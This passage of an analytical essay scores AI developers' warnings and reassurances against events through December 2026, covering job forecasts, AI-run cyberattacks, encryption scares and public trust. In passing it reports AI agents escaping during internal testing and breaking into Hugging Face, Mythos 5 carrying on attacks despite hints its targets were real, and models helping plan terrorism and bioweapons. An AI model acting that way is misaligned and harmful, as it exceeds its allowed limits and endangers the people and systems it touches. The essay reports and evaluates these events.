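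His forecast about jobs runs to May 2030. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Earlier that year, Anthropic's own economists analyzed the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They did find some sign that employers were hiring young people into those jobs more slowly.

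If the jobs fell at a steady rate to half over five years, about 16% would be gone by August 2026. The Stanford gap is similar in size, so the data don't rule out the forecast. But the gap began to open before Amodei made the forecast, covers only the most exposed jobs, and could partly reflect something other than AI, such as employers correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. Scoring the forecast in 2030 will also require a more precise definition of "eliminate", which might mean that half the jobs disappear or that AI does half of the work while employers keep the staff.

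### AI-run cyberattacks

Governments took up the warnings about hacking faster than any others. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called for quick action and said they expected frontier models to exceed what the industry was prepared for. The statement shows that officials believed the warning, but it isn't separate evidence of attacks.

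Retellings also exaggerated the danger. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the general who heads the National Security Agency (NSA). AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gives a milder account from an unnamed official. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, but this did not mean it could exploit them that fast.

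Later that month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". They were arguing against the export order, but their assessment also supports Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would spread.

Evidence of actual attacks comes largely from Anthropic. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. If Anthropic's account is accurate, attacks run largely by AI have happened. The damage has stayed far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei warned of in September 2026.

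### Models acting outside their instructions

Altman's 2023 concern about escape has the best independent support of any warning in the table, since Hugging Face itself reported the July 2026 break-in. But he had proposed testing for this danger before release, which would have been too late because the agents escaped during internal testing.

### Scoring the reassurances

People who played down the danger also made claims that events can check, as did the developers themselves:

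| Reassurance | Evidence by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, June 2023: fears of AI taking over the world are "preposterously ridiculous" | He gave no date or test | Too vague |
| Sacks, August 2025: the leading models are clustering, and none is leaving the rest behind | In British hacking tests, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as the version of Mythos Preview tested in April 2026 | Borne out |
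| Anthropic, July 2026: its models' break-ins were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model | In later tests, Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite strong hints that its targets were real | Not borne out |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026: companies have a "strong natural incentive" to make AI safe | The incentive exists, but he did not say what failures it would prevent | Too vague |
| Anthropic, November 2026: its new attack on encryption has no practical consequences for today's systems | Independent cryptographers agreed | Borne out |
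| US agencies, December 2026: AI companies' discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption | Some of the discoveries are still secret | Too early |

LeCun also thought, correctly, that the language models of 2023 were too limited to endanger humanity. Altman and Amodei mostly agreed with him, since they were warning about later systems. Sacks was right about the clustering, but it doesn't make any of the models safe.

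Anthropic's July reassurance may be the most useful entry for officials who suspect developers of exaggerating, because in this case the company that warned most about AI underestimated a risk within the company itself.

### Why a score can mislead

Dividing the successes by the total would not give a meaningful success rate, because AI executives have made hundreds of public predictions and anyone can make them look wise or foolish by choosing which to cite. Sacks recalled the jobs forecast as half of all white-collar jobs within two years, which is easier to ridicule than what Amodei said. Companies are just as likely to cite their successes. A developer could avoid much of this selective citing by publishing each forecast with a date, a probability and a test for deciding whether it came true.

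The terms of a forecast can also change after it is made. Amodei's prediction in March 2025 was about code in general, but in October he said it had come true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. The share Anthropic published for May 2026 was below 90%, perhaps because it included only code that had passed review and become part of the company's software.

A warning can also lead to precautions that prevent the harm it predicts, which is why Amodei's condition about guardrails makes his biology forecast hard to score. When little or no harm has occurred, testing models without safeguards is one way to tell whether precautions averted a real danger, since the models should show the dangerous ability only if the warning was right. Such tests have found dangerous hacking ability, but the public evidence on biology is much thinner. Repeating the novice trial with stronger models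 and no safeguards would be more informative than another year without an attack.

The developer giving a warning often also supplies the evidence for it. Only Anthropic can see most of what criminals type into Claude, so outsiders have to take its reports of misuse largely on trust. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a partial remedy by testing each other's models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons with little resistance. This finding needs confirmation, because companies benefit from finding fault with competitors. But Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent its other finding, that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models.

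### Encryption and the December assessment

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new cryptographic attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Anthropic said that neither affected any system in use. In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer judged the two results very different in quality.

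The next discovery caused a panic. In November Anthropic privately showed some cryptographers a new quantum attack on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems. Governments have been replacing widely used encryption such as RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break, with methods that should withstand one. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, traces how a speculative article in *Nature* on 26 November and a cryptic post about a new review group fed rumors that AI had broken encryption.

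Anthropic published its work on the attack on 30 November and said it had no practical consequences for today's security. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), one reviewer said the attack was a surprise "as a theoretical matter", but it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (NPR disclosed that Anthropic gives it money.) A panel of 21 independent cryptographers compared the attack with older ones. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that, at the sizes the two standards use, the new method would take far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical.

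Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, blamed employees of Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing ominous hints that made security teams lose a week of work. The complaint is fair if they did publish such hints. But a company staging a scare would be unlikely to announce that its discovery threatened nobody, and Anthropic had given the work to people who could contradict it.

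The day after Walsh's post, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". A US official said that this warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. The official would not say which companies had found it. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The White House task force and the six signatories of the accord repeated this assessment when they met on 3 December.

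Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements, which sound contradictory, were "answering different questions". Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once someone finds a way to break the encryption. Suppose an agency sends a file in 2030 under the old encryption, and the file must stay secret for 20 years. It is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before 2050. A method of breaking encryption that poses no immediate threat can therefore still be a good reason to upgrade now.

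The officials sensibly treated the issue as a priority rather than a reason to panic. The upgrade they recommended was already government policy, and agencies have until the end of 2030 to start using the new key-exchange methods on their most important systems. The advice is worth following even if the secret discovery turns out to be minor.

The agencies' reassurance is much harder to check than Anthropic's. Cryptographers could read Anthropic's papers and publish a verdict within hours, but only a small circle can examine the other discovery. The agencies reached their view "in consultation with these technology companies", so it is not fully independent of the developers. Their wording also doesn't rule out a threat that is immediate but not widespread, or one that becomes widespread in a few years. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported that Matthew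 Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed he had been briefed and called it "a big deal". Cloudflare sells security services, but it would also have to do much of the upgrading.

Secrecy is reasonable here because publishing a flaw before people can fix it helps attackers. But the government could have asked the panel of cryptographers to review the discovery in confidence and publish a short judgment of its seriousness. Panel members had reviewed Anthropic's work before publication in much the same way, and their verdict calmed the alarm more than the company or the government could have alone.

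### Who believes the warnings

Few experiments seem to have tested whether people believe AI companies in particular. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closest in 2025, with three experiments involving 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Because the experiments varied the subject of the headlines, they provide little evidence about whether the same warning is more convincing from a university than from Anthropic. A researcher could test this by showing people identical warnings randomly attributed to a developer, a scientist or a government agency.

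Evidence about officials is mostly individual cases. Hours before Anthropic published its November papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. They took the rumors seriously enough to ask questions, as officials should when they cannot judge a claim, but the request doesn't show that they believed the rumors.

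Research on persuasion suggests that listeners consider a speaker's interests. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, but not when he argued for weaker ones. By that logic, people who think a warning drives away an AI company's customers should find it more convincing than people who think it attracts investors.
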